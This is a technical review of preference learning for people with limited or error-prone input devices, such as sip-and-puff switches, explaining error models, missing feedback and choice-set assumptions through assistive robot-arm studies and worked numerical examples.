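# Preference learning from people who can give only sparse or noisy feedback

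## How a machine infers preferences from feedback, and what it assumes about errors

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what a person wants from their choices, ratings, corrections or demonstrations. Engineers use it when nobody can write a formula for the goal, for instance how close a robot should bring a cup to someone's face or which of two chatbot answers is more useful. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called a reward, that represents how much the person wants that outcome. People get tired and make mistakes, so every method also needs an error model, which is an assumption about how the recorded feedback differs from what the person wants.

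What a machine assumes about errors matters a great deal for some people. *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall) describes a 40-year-old woman with a spinal cord injury at the neck who steered a robotic arm by sipping and puffing on a tube. Her task was to move a cup from a shelf to a table. She succeeded on both of her attempts without software help, but the second took 167 seconds and 49 changes of control mode, and the arm hit something twice.

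Suppose a person gives commands only to steer a robotic arm, but the arm also uses them to infer her preferences, such as how close to the shelf it may pass or where on the table the cup should go. Some of the recorded commands are not the ones she meant. These errors could make the machine's estimate of her preferences either less precise or wrong. More feedback will sharpen an imprecise estimate, but it may only increase the machine's confidence in a wrong one.

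### Kinds of feedback and the interfaces that carry them

Most systems learn from one of four kinds of feedback. In a comparison, the person sees two outcomes and picks one. In a rating, the person gives a single outcome a score, or just a thumbs up or down. A correction changes what the robot is doing, as when someone pushes its arm away from a glass. A demonstration shows the whole task done the way the person wants it. These kinds of feedback take very different amounts of physical work. A person can answer a comparison with one breath, while a single run through the cup task took this woman about two minutes at best.

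The feedback channel is everything between what a person means and what the machine records: the body, the interface, the format of the question, and any software that decodes the signal. A sip-and-puff switch senses air pressure in a tube and usually distinguishes four commands, which are hard sip, soft sip, hard puff, and soft puff. In the cup study, soft breaths moved the arm back and forth along one dimension, and hard breaths switched it to another dimension. A head array is a set of switches mounted around the head. A gaze tracker follows the eyes, but people look at many things they don't want to select. A brain-computer interface picks up the brain's electrical activity, often through electrodes on the scalp, and a decoder turns it into commands.

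*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) reviews these channels and describes them as low in bandwidth, noisy and tiring to use. A robot's hand moves in six dimensions, three of position and three of rotation. Argall, in *robotic arm*, judges that controlling the arm with a head array or a sip-and-puff switch is too difficult to be practical unless the robot does part of the work. To do its part well, the robot has to infer what the person wants.

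### The standard model

The usual error model treats a piece of feedback as a choice c from a set C of things the person could have done, and makes better options exponentially more likely:

P(c) = exp(β × reward(c)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over every option in C

With only two options, A and B, this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (reward(A) − reward(B))))

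The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two options' rewards, so comparisons cannot show how much someone wants either option in absolute terms. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain this limit for language model training in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The consistency parameter β measures how reliably a person picks the option they value more. Much of the literature calls it rationality, and researchers who run choice surveys call it scale. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. If A is worth one unit more than B, a person with β = 0.5 picks A 62% of the time and a person with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time. Under this model, mistakes are common when the options are close in value and rare when they are far apart, but they are never more likely than correct answers. Because β multiplies the reward, comparisons alone cannot distinguish someone who cares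 mildly and answers consistently from someone who cares a great deal and answers erratically.

For a comparison, the choice set C is the two options on offer. For a demonstration, designers usually assume it is every motion the robot could make. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) analyses what happens when that assumption about the person is wrong.

The machine then learns by Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior, its assumption about the person's wishes before any feedback arrives, and multiplies the probability of each candidate reward by the probability of the recorded choice under that reward. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, one in which she prefers the cup on her left by one unit and one in which she prefers it on her right by the same margin. A single choice of "left" raises the probability of the first candidate to 88% if the machine assumes β =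 2, but only to 62% if it assumes β = 0.5, so the same feedback changes the machine's estimate more when the assumed β is higher.

Much of the model's appeal is that it covers many kinds of behaviour. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off all fit the same formula, provided the designer specifies the set of options the person chooses from and a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. For example, a person who switches the robot off has chosen "off" over doing nothing. "Off" translates into the robot stopping where it was, and doing nothing translates into it carrying on as planned, so the robot infers that the person valued stopping more. Because the different kinds of feedback share a formula, the robot can combine evidence from them in one calculation.

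Jeon and her co-authors also gave a reason to expect people to behave this way. Herbert Simon had proposed that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. The researchers model a satisficer as someone who earns, on average, a fixed amount ε less than the best available reward. Many patterns of choice have that average shortfall. They select the one with maximum entropy, which assumes nothing beyond the shortfall, and this gives the exponential formula above. A larger ε gives a smaller β. β is infinite when the shortfall is zero and 0 when a person chooses at random.

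The argument justifies the formula when all we know about a person's errors is the size of the shortfall. Engineers know more than that about a sip-and-puff user. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) lists causes of unintended commands, including the use of breath for both moving and switching modes, difficulty regulating breath, fatigue, stress, and saliva in the straw. The standard model assumes that people slip less often when a slip would be worse for them, but saliva in the straw can cause a slip however bad the result would be.

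Even so, the model remains the default. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and corrections. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard approaches use one fixed β for the overall noisiness of the feedback, and proposes varying it. Some researchers already give each annotator a separate β. Liu and colleagues find even this restrictive, since the same annotator can be reliable on some prompts and much less so on others.

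### Too little feedback, random noise and structured distortion

When feedback is scarce, the prior can determine what the machine concludes. Suppose most earlier users wanted the cup on the right, so the machine starts out 90% sure of "right". If it assumes β = 2, two answers of "left" are enough to change its conclusion. If it assumes β = 0.5, which treats each answer as less reliable, it needs five. Under the second assumption, a woman who correctly answers "left" three times and then has to rest will keep getting her cup on the right.

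Real answers from someone with a low β also contradict one another, so the machine needs even more of them. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two options a person prefers grows as 1/(β²δ²), where δ is the size of the preference. Halving β quadruples the number of comparisons, and the people this affects may be those who find each answer hardest to give.

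Random noise means errors that are equally likely in either direction and do not depend on what the person wants. Suppose someone prefers A to B 90% of the time, and the feedback channel flips 20% of answers, regardless of which option the person chose. The machine then records A 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and a learner that fits a Bradley–Terry model to this record will estimate the reward gap at less than half its true size. In general, a symmetric error rate e shrinks the recorded preference rate's distance from 50% by a factor of 1 − 2e, so the learner can still tell which option the person prefers as long as e is below one half.

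Experiments on reward models, functions fitted to human feedback that score how much a person wants an outcome, support this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found the same learning trend when random noise flipped 33.6% of 300,000 comparison labels as when the labels were clean, though its theory predicts that the trend needs more comparisons to emerge with noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted a quarter of the labels at random, and the model still scored close to its noise-free result on a standard benchmark. Its score fell to about chance only when the labels were entirely random. For a single user, then, random noise mostly means that more labels are needed, although when several people's labels are pooled, the noisier ones can count for less.

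Structured distortion pushes recorded feedback in a particular direction, so more data does not remove it. With two switches, for example, presses for A might always register correctly while 40% of presses for B register as A, perhaps because B needs a harder breath. If a person wants B 70% of the time, the machine records B only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time and wrongly infers that the person prefers A. The same error occurs for anyone who wants B between 50% and about 83% of the time.

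Overall, 28% of this person's presses are wrong, less than the 33.6% in the scaling experiment, where learning continued much as before. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine will misread someone. A thousand more presses would bring the record closer to 58% and make the machine nearly certain of the wrong answer, whatever positive β it assumed.

A designer can sometimes make one-sided errors symmetric by randomly swapping the positions of the two options. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this swapping to show when the two kinds of label error are equivalent. With the faulty switch, the designer would have to shuffle the outcomes before the person answers, so that each is on the bad switch half the time. The error rate then averages 20% for both outcomes, and the machine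 records the preferred one 62% of the time. This works because the fault is in the switch. It doesn't help someone steering an arm by breath, because a given command always has the same effect.

Rankings can also reverse without any one-sided error. Xing gives an example with three options whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. People favour the best option over each of the others only slightly, because the differences are hard to see. They favour the middle option over the worst by a wide margin, because that difference is obvious. The majority is correct for every pair, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the middle option first because its one clear win raises its estimated reward so much. If people had been equally inattentive to all three pairs, the rewards would only have been rescaled. Xing studies attention, but the algebra is the same if the unevenness comes from a switch that works better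 for some answers than for others.

Choices alone do not reveal which of these situations holds. Xing proves that the same record of choices is compatible with many combinations of reward, reliability and built-in bias, and that neither a larger model nor more answers of the same kind will distinguish them. Someone has to measure the channel another way, for example by asking the person to give a known command and checking what arrives. Another approach is to simulate people whose errors are known in advance and see how much harm a wrong error model does.

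### Feedback that is missing for a reason

Missing answers only delay learning if they go missing by chance. They mislead the machine when the reason for the silence is related to what the person wants or to which outcome they are shown. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study signals such as copying a chatbot's answer, which appear only if the user likes the answer and bothers to act. Users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good piece of conversation.

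The same could happen with a robot. Say a woman likes two of its behaviours equally and approves of each 80% of the time. When the robot is at rest, she signals nine out of ten of her approvals. When it is moving, she needs the tube for steering and signals only three out of ten. The machine therefore records approval 72% of the time for a behaviour performed at rest and 24% for one performed in motion. If it counts silence as dislike, it will infer that she likes the first three times as often as the second. Wang, Yang and their co-authors propose estimating the chance of a signal alongside the preference. Their proof that this removes the bias requires the estimated probabilities to be right, which is hard to achieve for a new user on an unfamiliar interface.

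Tests of robot learning can ignore why people skip questions. B-Pref, a 2021 set of simulated teachers, includes one that may skip a question when both options are poor. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) borrows these teachers but skips answers at random, because each item in its data contains only one labelled stretch of behaviour. A method could do well on that test and still misread people who stop answering when they dislike what they see.

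Corrections raise the same issue, because many methods take the absence of a correction as approval. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise a robot arm through 64 placements and push it back on course when they saw fit. The robot was set to succeed in a quarter of the trials for half the participants and in three quarters for the rest. People tended to withhold needed corrections when the robot was less competent, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted, even though they believed they would earn more for each success. All the participants could stand for an hour and move the arm by hand, whereas someone who has to correct a robot through a straw-operated controller has more reasons to let an error pass.

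## Sip-and-puff control: the command meant and the command measured

On a sip-and-puff switch, only the force of a breath separates a command to move the robot from a command to change its control mode, which sets the dimension it moves along. A user who puffs slightly too hard when trying to slide a cup to the left will change mode instead, and her next gentle puff may lift the cup or tip it over. She also has to change mode often, because a one-dimensional interface needs six modes to cover an arm's full position and rotation, and usually a seventh to open and close the gripper (*Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, 2020).

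Anything that changes the measured pressure, such as fatigue or saliva in the straw, can cause one command to be registered as another, and some of these errors could occur mostly in one direction. For example, if a tired person can no longer reach the threshold for a hard breath, her hard breaths register as soft ones, while her soft breaths still register correctly.

Both the breathing and the restricted mapping from signals to commands make a sip-and-puff switch difficult to use. Gopinath and colleagues ran a pilot comparison of a joystick, a head array and a sip-and-puff switch on two computer games, one about following a path and one about responding to prompted commands. They then gave the joystick and head array the same mapping as the sip-and-puff switch, which produces too few signals to use theirs. With the same mapping, people used the three devices in much the same way, and they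 performed worse with the joystick and head array than they had before. A consistency parameter estimated from someone's sip-and-puff commands would therefore partly measure the mapping, and the same person could look more reliable with a different one.

Schweitzer and Campeau-Lecours (2020), in *Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface*, found something similar on a real robotic arm. Their ordinary interface scrolled through the modes on a screen, and the user puffed when the right one lit up. Their alternative let the user pick a mode directly with a short code of sips and puffs. Eight healthy participants finished three household tasks 30% to 42% faster with the codes, but the time the arm spent moving did not differ detectably. Nearly all the time saved was in choosing modes. With the scrolling menu, participants sometimes missed the mode they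 wanted and had to wait for it to come round again.

### A model with two versions of each breath

Most robot control software treats the command it receives as the command the person meant. Gopinath and colleagues keep the two apart. In their model, a person first wants an action a, such as "move right" or "switch mode". She then chooses a breath i that she believes will produce it. Finally, the switch records a breath m, which may differ from i. The system sees only m and works backwards with Bayes' rule:

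P(a | m) ∝ P(a) × the sum, over every possible breath i, of P(m | i) × P(i | a)

P(i | a) describes how well the person remembers which breath goes with each action. To measure it, the researchers showed each participant a picture of an action and gave them five seconds to select the matching breath. Participants repeated the training and the test until they reached a minimum proficiency.

P(m | i) is the probability that the switch measures command m when the person intends command i. To estimate it, the researchers showed the name of a breath on a screen, such as "soft puff", and gave the participant five seconds to produce it, with no feedback on whether it had worked. Since they knew which breath each participant was trying to make, they could count how often the switch recorded something else.

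P(a) describes what the person is likely to want before the breath arrives. Gopinath and colleagues say that a designer can also learn this from a user's own driving. In their experiment, however, it came from the task, since every participant had to follow a set path and the best next command was known. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues later described this knowledge as easy to get in a simulation and hard to get in real use. P(a) was therefore an assumption about sensible behaviour, while the other two probabilities were measured for each person.

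The system finds the most probable action, looks up the breath that would correctly produce it, and compares this with the recorded breath. If the two match, the command goes through. If they differ and the system's uncertainty is below a preset threshold, it can filter the command (block it) or correct it (carry out the inferred action instead). Above the threshold, the recorded command goes through unchanged. The system measures uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when every action is equally likely.

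### The ten-person study

Gopinath and colleagues tested the system with ten people, who used a sip-and-puff switch to steer a simulated robot. The robot could move in two directions and rotate, so there were three modes. In each trial, the participant had 50 seconds to follow a path to a target position and orientation. Each participant did 12 trials with no help, 12 with filtering and 12 with correction, for a total of 360 trials across the study.

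Correction gave the shortest trial times and significantly improved the success rate. Participants also ended closer to the target and reported a significantly lower workload on a standard questionnaire. Filtering gave the longest times of the three conditions. The researchers attribute this to the fact that two wrong mode switches in a row sometimes lead to the right mode, since with three modes two steps anticlockwise equal one step clockwise. This could happen when participants had no help, but the filter stopped every wrong attempt. Participants still rated filtering as easier and more efficient than no help, and strongly preferred correction to both.

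In successful trials, people used exactly five mode switches with either kind of assistance and up to three times as many without it. Five was the optimal number, and assisted users matched it because the system had access to the optimal route and enforced the switches. The times, success rates and workload scores are better evidence that the assistance was useful, though they also depend on the system having access to the person's assigned destination.

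In simulations the researchers ran beforehand, assistance helped less as the simulated users became more likely to choose the wrong breath for the action they wanted. This was one reason for training participants to a set standard before the main test.

Neither the 2020 preprint nor the published conference paper reports whether any of the ten participants had a motor impairment. The study therefore shows that modelling a person's input errors can help when the goal is known, but not whether five-second prompts capture the errors of someone with a spinal cord injury, whose breathing may change over a day of use. Gopinath and colleagues plan to model fatigue later.

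### When the system overrides a real wish

Suppose that when a particular user means a hard puff, the switch records a hard puff 90% of the time, and when she means a soft one, it records a hard one 20% of the time. Assume she always remembers which breath gives which command, so the only errors are in the breath itself. The switch now records a hard puff.

If the context makes a soft puff 95% likely beforehand, the two explanations have weights of 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 for soft and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for hard. The probability that she meant "soft" is then 0.19 ÷ 0.235 = 81%. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the same recorded puff would leave only an 18% chance that she meant "soft". Her breathing and the switch are the same in both cases, so the correction depends on the system's prior probabilities for what a sensible user would want.

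This expectation may be wrong for her. She might want to take the cup the long way round to keep it away from a laptop, which requires switching modes at a point where the shortest route does not. Suppose she wants to switch modes there half the time. Then she meant 82% of the hard puffs that reach the system, but a system that gives "soft" a 95% probability will replace all the hard puffs with soft ones, if its safeguard allows.

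Whether the safeguard catches this depends on its entropy threshold. For two options at 81% and 19%, the entropy is 0.70, on a scale where 1 means an even split. Gopinath and colleagues describe their threshold only as "predefined", but Nejati Javaremi and colleagues used 0.9 on a normalised scale when they moved the method to a real arm. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would override her.

The threshold does protect her in milder cases. With these error rates, "soft" becomes the more probable reading once the system's prior for it passes 82%, but the entropy drops below 0.9 only when the prior passes about 91%. Between those two figures, the system still accepts the hard puff even though it rates "soft" as more probable. A stricter threshold of 0.5 would also preserve her command at a prior of 95%, but not at 99%, where the entropy is about 0.26. The safeguard is weakest for the commands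 the system rates least likely, because a strong prior leaves little entropy whether or not the prior is right.

### Replacing the assumption about sensible users

Later work from the same laboratory was designed to avoid predicting the user's goal. In the version that Nejati Javaremi and colleagues put on a real robot arm, the system calculates where each command would move the arm. If the arm would stay clear of known objects, the command goes through. If the arm would hit something, the system treats the command as unintended and estimates the intended one from the timing of recent commands. It carries out the estimated command if its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is low enough, and otherwise blocks the movement.

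Two people with spinal cord injuries tried the system on the cup task, each doing two runs with assistance and two without. The first, a 40-year-old woman, had two collisions without assistance and none with it, and her times hardly changed. The second, a 58-year-old man, had 11 collisions without assistance and none with it. His average time fell from about 490 seconds to about 350, though he completed the task only once in each condition. The number of mode switches rose for both, which the researchers attribute either to corrections by the system or to wrong guesses about what the person wanted.

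Both participants also found the robot obstructive. The new rule assumes much less about a person's wishes than a complete route does, but it still assumes that nobody ever wants the arm to touch an object. The rule would constantly hinder a person who wants to nudge a box aside with the gripper.

In *Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance*, Loke and Argall (2025) infer the intended breath more directly, using a small neural sequence model trained on how people operate a sip-and-puff switch. The method needs no model of the user's goals, the robot or the surroundings. In a study with participants who had spinal cord injuries, it reduced collisions, and users preferred it to unassisted control for ease and intuitiveness. Such a system can still misread an unusual way of breathing, but it does not intervene just because the user chooses an unusual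 route.

### What a reward learner could use

None of these control studies involves reward learning. The systems infer what a person means by each command without estimating what she likes over time. The same commands could serve both purposes, though. In *Information Extraction Under Communication Constraints with Assistive Robots*, Argall proposed that a robot should learn from ordinary steering, because people with limited interfaces have little capacity to spare for separate feedback. The robot treats agreement between the person's commands and what it would have done as a reward, and disagreement as a correction or a penalty.

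Under that scheme, a poorly executed breath becomes a false correction. Argall suggests judging agreement over a series of commands instead of one at a time, which she expects to be more stable. That helps with random noise, but not when a tired user's hard breaths regularly register as soft.

The measured-given-intended term, P(m | i), could deal with this. A reward learner would keep the standard model for the choice a person means to make and add a second step for the channel:

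P(m | reward) = the sum, over every possible intended choice i, of P(m | i) × P(i | reward)

The faulty switch from the previous section loses 40% of presses for B, so a person who wants B 70% of the time seems to want it only 42% of the time. A learner given the error rates can divide 42% by 0.6 to recover the 70%. It will need more answers than it would with a perfect switch, but they will now lead it to the right conclusion.

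The term also changes how much a single answer counts. Suppose a woman answers questions by breath, with a soft puff for "left" and a hard puff for "right", and the switch has the error rates from the hard-puff example. The machine is comparing two possibilities, that she prefers left by three units of reward or that she prefers right by three. With β = 2 and no term for the channel, one recorded "right" favours a preference for right by about 400 to 1, because the standard model treats a mistake over so large a difference as nearly impossible. With the term, the same answer favours it by only about 4.5 to 1. Lowering β would also make the machine more cautious, but only by modelling her as nearly indifferent to which side the cup is on.

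The correction depends on how accurately the error rates are measured. In the case study by Nejati Javaremi and colleagues, the tests used to build the personal models differed from normal use of the arm and confused the participants. The woman became confused during the second test, and her models were noisy. *Curating User-Defined Interface Maps For Robot Teleoperation* (Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used another method to identify the intended command. Participants watched a robot's movement, said aloud which command they would like to use for it, and then gave that command while their input was recorded. Comparing the two revealed errors such as a signal in the wrong direction, an extra signal on another channel, and brief drops to zero. None of the ten participants had motor impairments, and the method requires a person who can describe an intended input clearly.

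A designer who adds such a term should train the learner on the measured commands, not on commands that an assistance system has already corrected. The corrected commands would include many soft puffs that the user never made. In the hard-puff example, the learner would count the system's 95% expectation as evidence of the user's wishes, and its estimate of her preference for the ordinary route would rise each time the system overrode her.

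A similar risk arises in *Interface-Aware Trajectory Reconstruction of Limited Demonstrations for Robot Learning* (Barsoum, Nejati Javaremi and colleagues, 2026), which presents an algorithm that uses the interface's limits to clean up demonstrations before a robot learns from them. If the arm moves along one axis and then another under joystick control, the algorithm treats the sequence as deliberate and keeps it, because the joystick could have moved the arm along both axes at once. If the person used a sip-and-puff switch, the algorithm treats the same sequence as a side effect of the interface and merges the two movements, unless an obstacle is close or the gripper is opening or closing.

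This shortened the sip-and-puff demonstrations by a third on average. But someone carrying a full cup may want to lift it first and then move it across. The researchers acknowledge that their algorithm cannot yet recognise when a sip-and-puff user intends this sequence, so the robot would learn the preference from a joystick user but not from a sip-and-puff user. So far, only one of the researchers has given demonstrations, and a study with the intended users is still to come.

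### Inputs that a device cannot make

Estimating P(m | i) requires the intended input to arrive at least sometimes, but for some users it never does. In *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots*, Ranganeni, Ponto and Cakmak (2023) asked 10 people with motor impairments and 13 without to drive a mobile robot around a kitchen through a web page. Users could make the robot move for two seconds per click, keep it moving while they held the button, or start it with one click and stop it with another.

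One participant, a 46-year-old man with paralysis in his arms and legs, used a head array that could not press and hold. One of the two driving displays required holding by default, so he could not complete the task with those settings, although he completed the tasks with others. A learner that counts a held button as approval of a movement would never record approval from him. Accounting for an error rate would not fix this, because the data would not show when he wanted to hold. The designer has to offer an input he can make, such as the pair of clicks.

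The study also shows that a physical limit can look like a preference. None of the participants with motor impairments chose the two-second steps, because repeated clicking tired them. Some participants without impairments chose the steps because they worried that continuous movement might damage the robot. A system that treated choosing the steps as a sign of caution would infer that the participants with impairments cared less about damage, when they were avoiding fatigue.

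The same can happen when a person can make only part of the movement that a control requires. *HAT* (Padmanabha, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a cap that steers a robot by the tilt of the wearer's head. The robot starts moving at 15 degrees of tilt and reaches full speed at 45. One of the two participants with motor impairments had limited movement in his neck. Someone who can tilt only 25 degrees could never command more than a third of the top speed, and a robot that learned its pace from these commands would always move slowly for that person.

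## Joystick demonstrations by people who cannot show what they want

If a person's neck movement lets her command only a third of a robot's top speed, she cannot demonstrate anything faster. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) study the same problem for whole demonstrations. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robotic arm to carry a cup of coffee. She wants the cup level, but she has to coordinate many joints through a few controls, and the best she can do is keep the cup from turning upside down.

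Robots often learn from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make the demonstration a good choice among the available motions. Designers normally include every motion the arm could make in this choice set, even those a person cannot produce with the joystick. Suppose a person spills a cup because she cannot keep it level with the joystick, although the arm is capable of doing so. A robot that assumes she could have shown the level motion will infer that she wanted the spill.

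Even if the joystick records every command correctly, the robot will misinterpret the person's demonstration because it makes wrong assumptions about what else she could have done. This differs from the sip-and-puff switch, where the machine sometimes recorded a command the person did not mean.

### The coffee example in numbers

Suppose a person can demonstrate spilling 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the coffee, and the robot initially considers two rewards equally likely. The "spill little" reward is the share of coffee that stays in the cup, and the "spill much" reward is the share that spills. The consistency parameter β is 5, and the person demonstrates a 75% spill.

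If the robot assumes she could have shown any of the five, the standard model gives a 75% spill a probability of 3.5 ÷ 207.6 = 1.7% under "spill little" and 42.5 ÷ 207.6 = 20.5% under "spill much". By Bayes' rule, the robot then assigns a 92% probability to her wanting to spill much.

If the robot assumes she could only have spilled 75% or 100%, the probability of spilling 75% becomes 3.5 ÷ (3.5 + 1) = 78% under "spill little" and 42.5 ÷ (42.5 + 148.4) = 22% under "spill much". The robot then assigns a 78% probability to her wanting to spill little.

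Repeating the demonstration makes both robots more certain. After three spills of 75%, the first robot favours "spill much" by about 1,800 to 1, while the second favours "spill little" by about 43 to 1. Lowering β does not correct the first robot's error. At β = 1, a single demonstration still gives it a 62% belief in "spill much", and it wrongly favours "spill much" at any β above zero.

### Too much ability or too little

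No robot will know a person's choice set exactly, so Jonnavittula and Losey ask which kind of mistake about it is safer. To simplify the problem, they assume that the person always gives the best demonstration she can, which means β is infinite. Each demonstration then either rules out a candidate reward or leaves it possible. They compare the robot with an ideal learner that knows the person's true choice set.

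The coffee example illustrates their results if we add a third candidate, "spill exactly 75%", which would fit someone pouring most of her coffee into a friend's cup. The ideal learner takes into account that the person could only have shown 75% or 100%. It rules out "spill much", because she would then have shown 100%. It keeps both "spill little" and "spill exactly 75%", because 75% is her best option under either.

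The first proposition is that a robot keeps the same candidates as the ideal learner or fewer if it overestimates her ability, and the same or more if it underestimates her ability. Overestimating therefore makes the robot overconfident, and underestimating makes it too cautious.

The next two propositions describe the worst cases. A robot that overestimates her ability can become certain of the wrong reward. If it assumes she could have produced any of the five spills, it rules out every candidate except "spill exactly 75%", even if she was trying to keep the cup level. The robot can also learn nothing if it underestimates her ability. If it assumes she could only have shown a 75% spill, it can't rule out any of the three candidates, so its beliefs don't change.

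Learning nothing is usually safer than learning the wrong preference, because an uncertain robot has a reason to ask or to leave the person in control. But if the robot has to act anyway, it will act on its prior, which may come from other people's preferences.

The fourth proposition concerns a robot that simply waits for the person to reveal her limits. Each demonstration does show something she can do, but she is trying to teach the task, so she avoids the bad ones. If she could give n different demonstrations, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the chance of seeing her worst one in N attempts is at most:

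1 − ((n − 2 + exp(β)) ÷ (n − 1 + exp(β)))^N

Suppose she can either tilt the cup or turn it over, and β is 5. The chance that she turns it over in any one demonstration is about 0.7%, and the chance that she does so at least once in 50 is 29%. The robot would need more than 100 demonstrations to have an even chance of seeing it at least once, and it would need even more if she were a more reliable teacher, with a higher β.

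Researchers can instead test what a person can reach. *Control Interface Remapping for Bias-Aware Assistive Teleoperation* (2022) describes a task in which people with motor impairments used a three-axis joystick to steer a dot to targets spread around the control space. Of the eight recruits, five had survived a stroke and three had spinal cord injuries. Two of the stroke survivors could not finish, one because of severely reduced arm mobility and the other because of fatigue, and were excluded from the analysis. This kind of test may be hardest to complete for the people with the smallest choice sets.

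### How the algorithm invents alternatives

Jonnavittula and Losey propose building the choice set from the demonstrations. They assume that the person could only have done things similar to, or simpler than, what she did. Their algorithm generates three kinds of alternatives.

The robot creates noisier alternatives by randomly bending the demonstrated path, as if the person's hand had slipped on the joystick. For sparser ones, it searches for commands that reduce the total amount of steering while keeping the path close to the demonstration. A number λ sets how much weight it gives to reducing steering relative to staying close. For more constant ones, it runs a similar search that penalises changes in the command from one moment to the next. The robot adds all of these alternatives to the real demonstrations and applies the usual learning rule to the combined set.

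Keeping a cup upright with a joystick takes many small adjustments. Someone who skipped some of them, or held the joystick steady, would probably spill more. Compared with those alternatives, a 75% spill looks like an attempt to keep the coffee in the cup.

The method depends on the alternatives being worse than the demonstration. If the algorithm generated a 50% spill instead of a 100% spill, the robot in the two-reward example would assign a 78% probability to "spill much". If the algorithm generated one of each, the robot would learn nothing. People whose steering is already sparse and constant pose another difficulty. A sip-and-puff user moves the arm along one dimension at a time, so a simplified version of her demonstration might be almost the same as the original.

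Analysts who estimate preferences from recorded choices, such as supermarket purchases, often compare a person's choice with only some of the options she had. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, points out that this generally requires a correction for how the analyst picked those options. Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm picks its comparison options based on what the person did, so it may need a similar correction.

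A version that always added the next-worse spill would produce the pair 75% and 100% only after a demonstration of 75%. Her choice could then be inferred from the pair alone, and the correction would cancel all the evidence about her wishes. The 78% belief in "spill little" is therefore justified only if 75% and 100% were her only options, not if the pair was a substitute for a larger set.

### The student study

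Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the algorithm on simulated people with limits, such as a driver who had to steer three cars through an obstacle course but could control only one at a time. Robots that assumed the person could give any demonstration were overconfident. The new algorithm was more cautious and used the flawed demonstrations to work out what the simulated people wanted.

They then recruited ten students from Virginia Tech, with a mean age of 22, to teach a seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick. The students gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks, and the researchers made each task impossible to demonstrate properly:

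- In the first, the arm had to rotate around an obstacle to drop rubbish in a bin, but the students could control only the position of its hand.
- In the second, they had to stack a marker precisely while the system added random noise to the arm's motion.
- In the third, they had to carry coffee upright, but moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup.

Three methods learned from the same demonstrations. The first assumed the students could have given any demonstration, and it learned to reproduce their flawed ones. The second compared their demonstrations only with noisy versions, which was not enough to reveal what the students wanted. The third, the full algorithm, came closest to the true reward and produced nearly optimal motions. The students rated it significantly higher than the other two, and one student called it "the only one I would trust".

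These results show that the algorithm can infer what people want when a limit keeps them from demonstrating it, but not how it behaves when there is no limit. The researchers set the tasks, so they knew what every student wanted, and they chose limits that made every demonstration fall short of it. The study therefore never tested a case where someone wanted the cup tilted. It also didn't recruit disabled people, whose limits may vary with fatigue and may differ from those created by removing some of a joystick's functions.

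The algorithm also needs tuning, and Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that the right settings may depend on the environment. When the user is a disabled person at home, nobody knows the true reward, so the settings can't be tuned against it.

### The case for assuming more ability

Freedman, Shah and Dragan give nearly the opposite advice in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, suggesting that designers err towards a large choice set. They simulated a person demonstrating routes across grids containing lava, and a robot inferring how much she minded the lava and the route's length. They ran 24 trials with randomly drawn choice sets for each kind of mistake about the set. Robots tended to be overconfident when they assumed too few options and underconfident when they assumed too many.

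This conflicts with Jonnavittula and Losey's first proposition, probably because of how the robots interpreted the demonstrations. The simulated person always gave her best available route, but the robot used the standard formula with a finite β, which allows for mistakes. Under that formula, removing options can increase the robot's confidence. If someone shows a 0% spill, a robot that considers all five spills favours "spill little" over "spill much" by 148 to 1. A robot that leaves out 25% and 50%, the two closest alternatives, favours it by 186 to 1.

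The two groups' advice is easier to reconcile. Freedman, Shah and Dragan measured regret, meaning how much worse the robot performed than one that knew the true choice set. When the person could show the best route, assuming too many options gave an average regret of −0.04, slightly better than knowing the true set, and assuming too few gave 0.04. When the best route existed only in the robot's oversized set, as in the coffee example, the average was 0.23. So by their own figures, a small set is better for someone who cannot show what she wants, though the median regret was zero in every case and individual results varied far more than these averages.

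They also prove that mistakes about the choice set cancel out on average under certain symmetry conditions. One condition is that the person would give the same demonstration whichever set she had. This condition excludes someone who spills coffee only because she can't hold the cup level.

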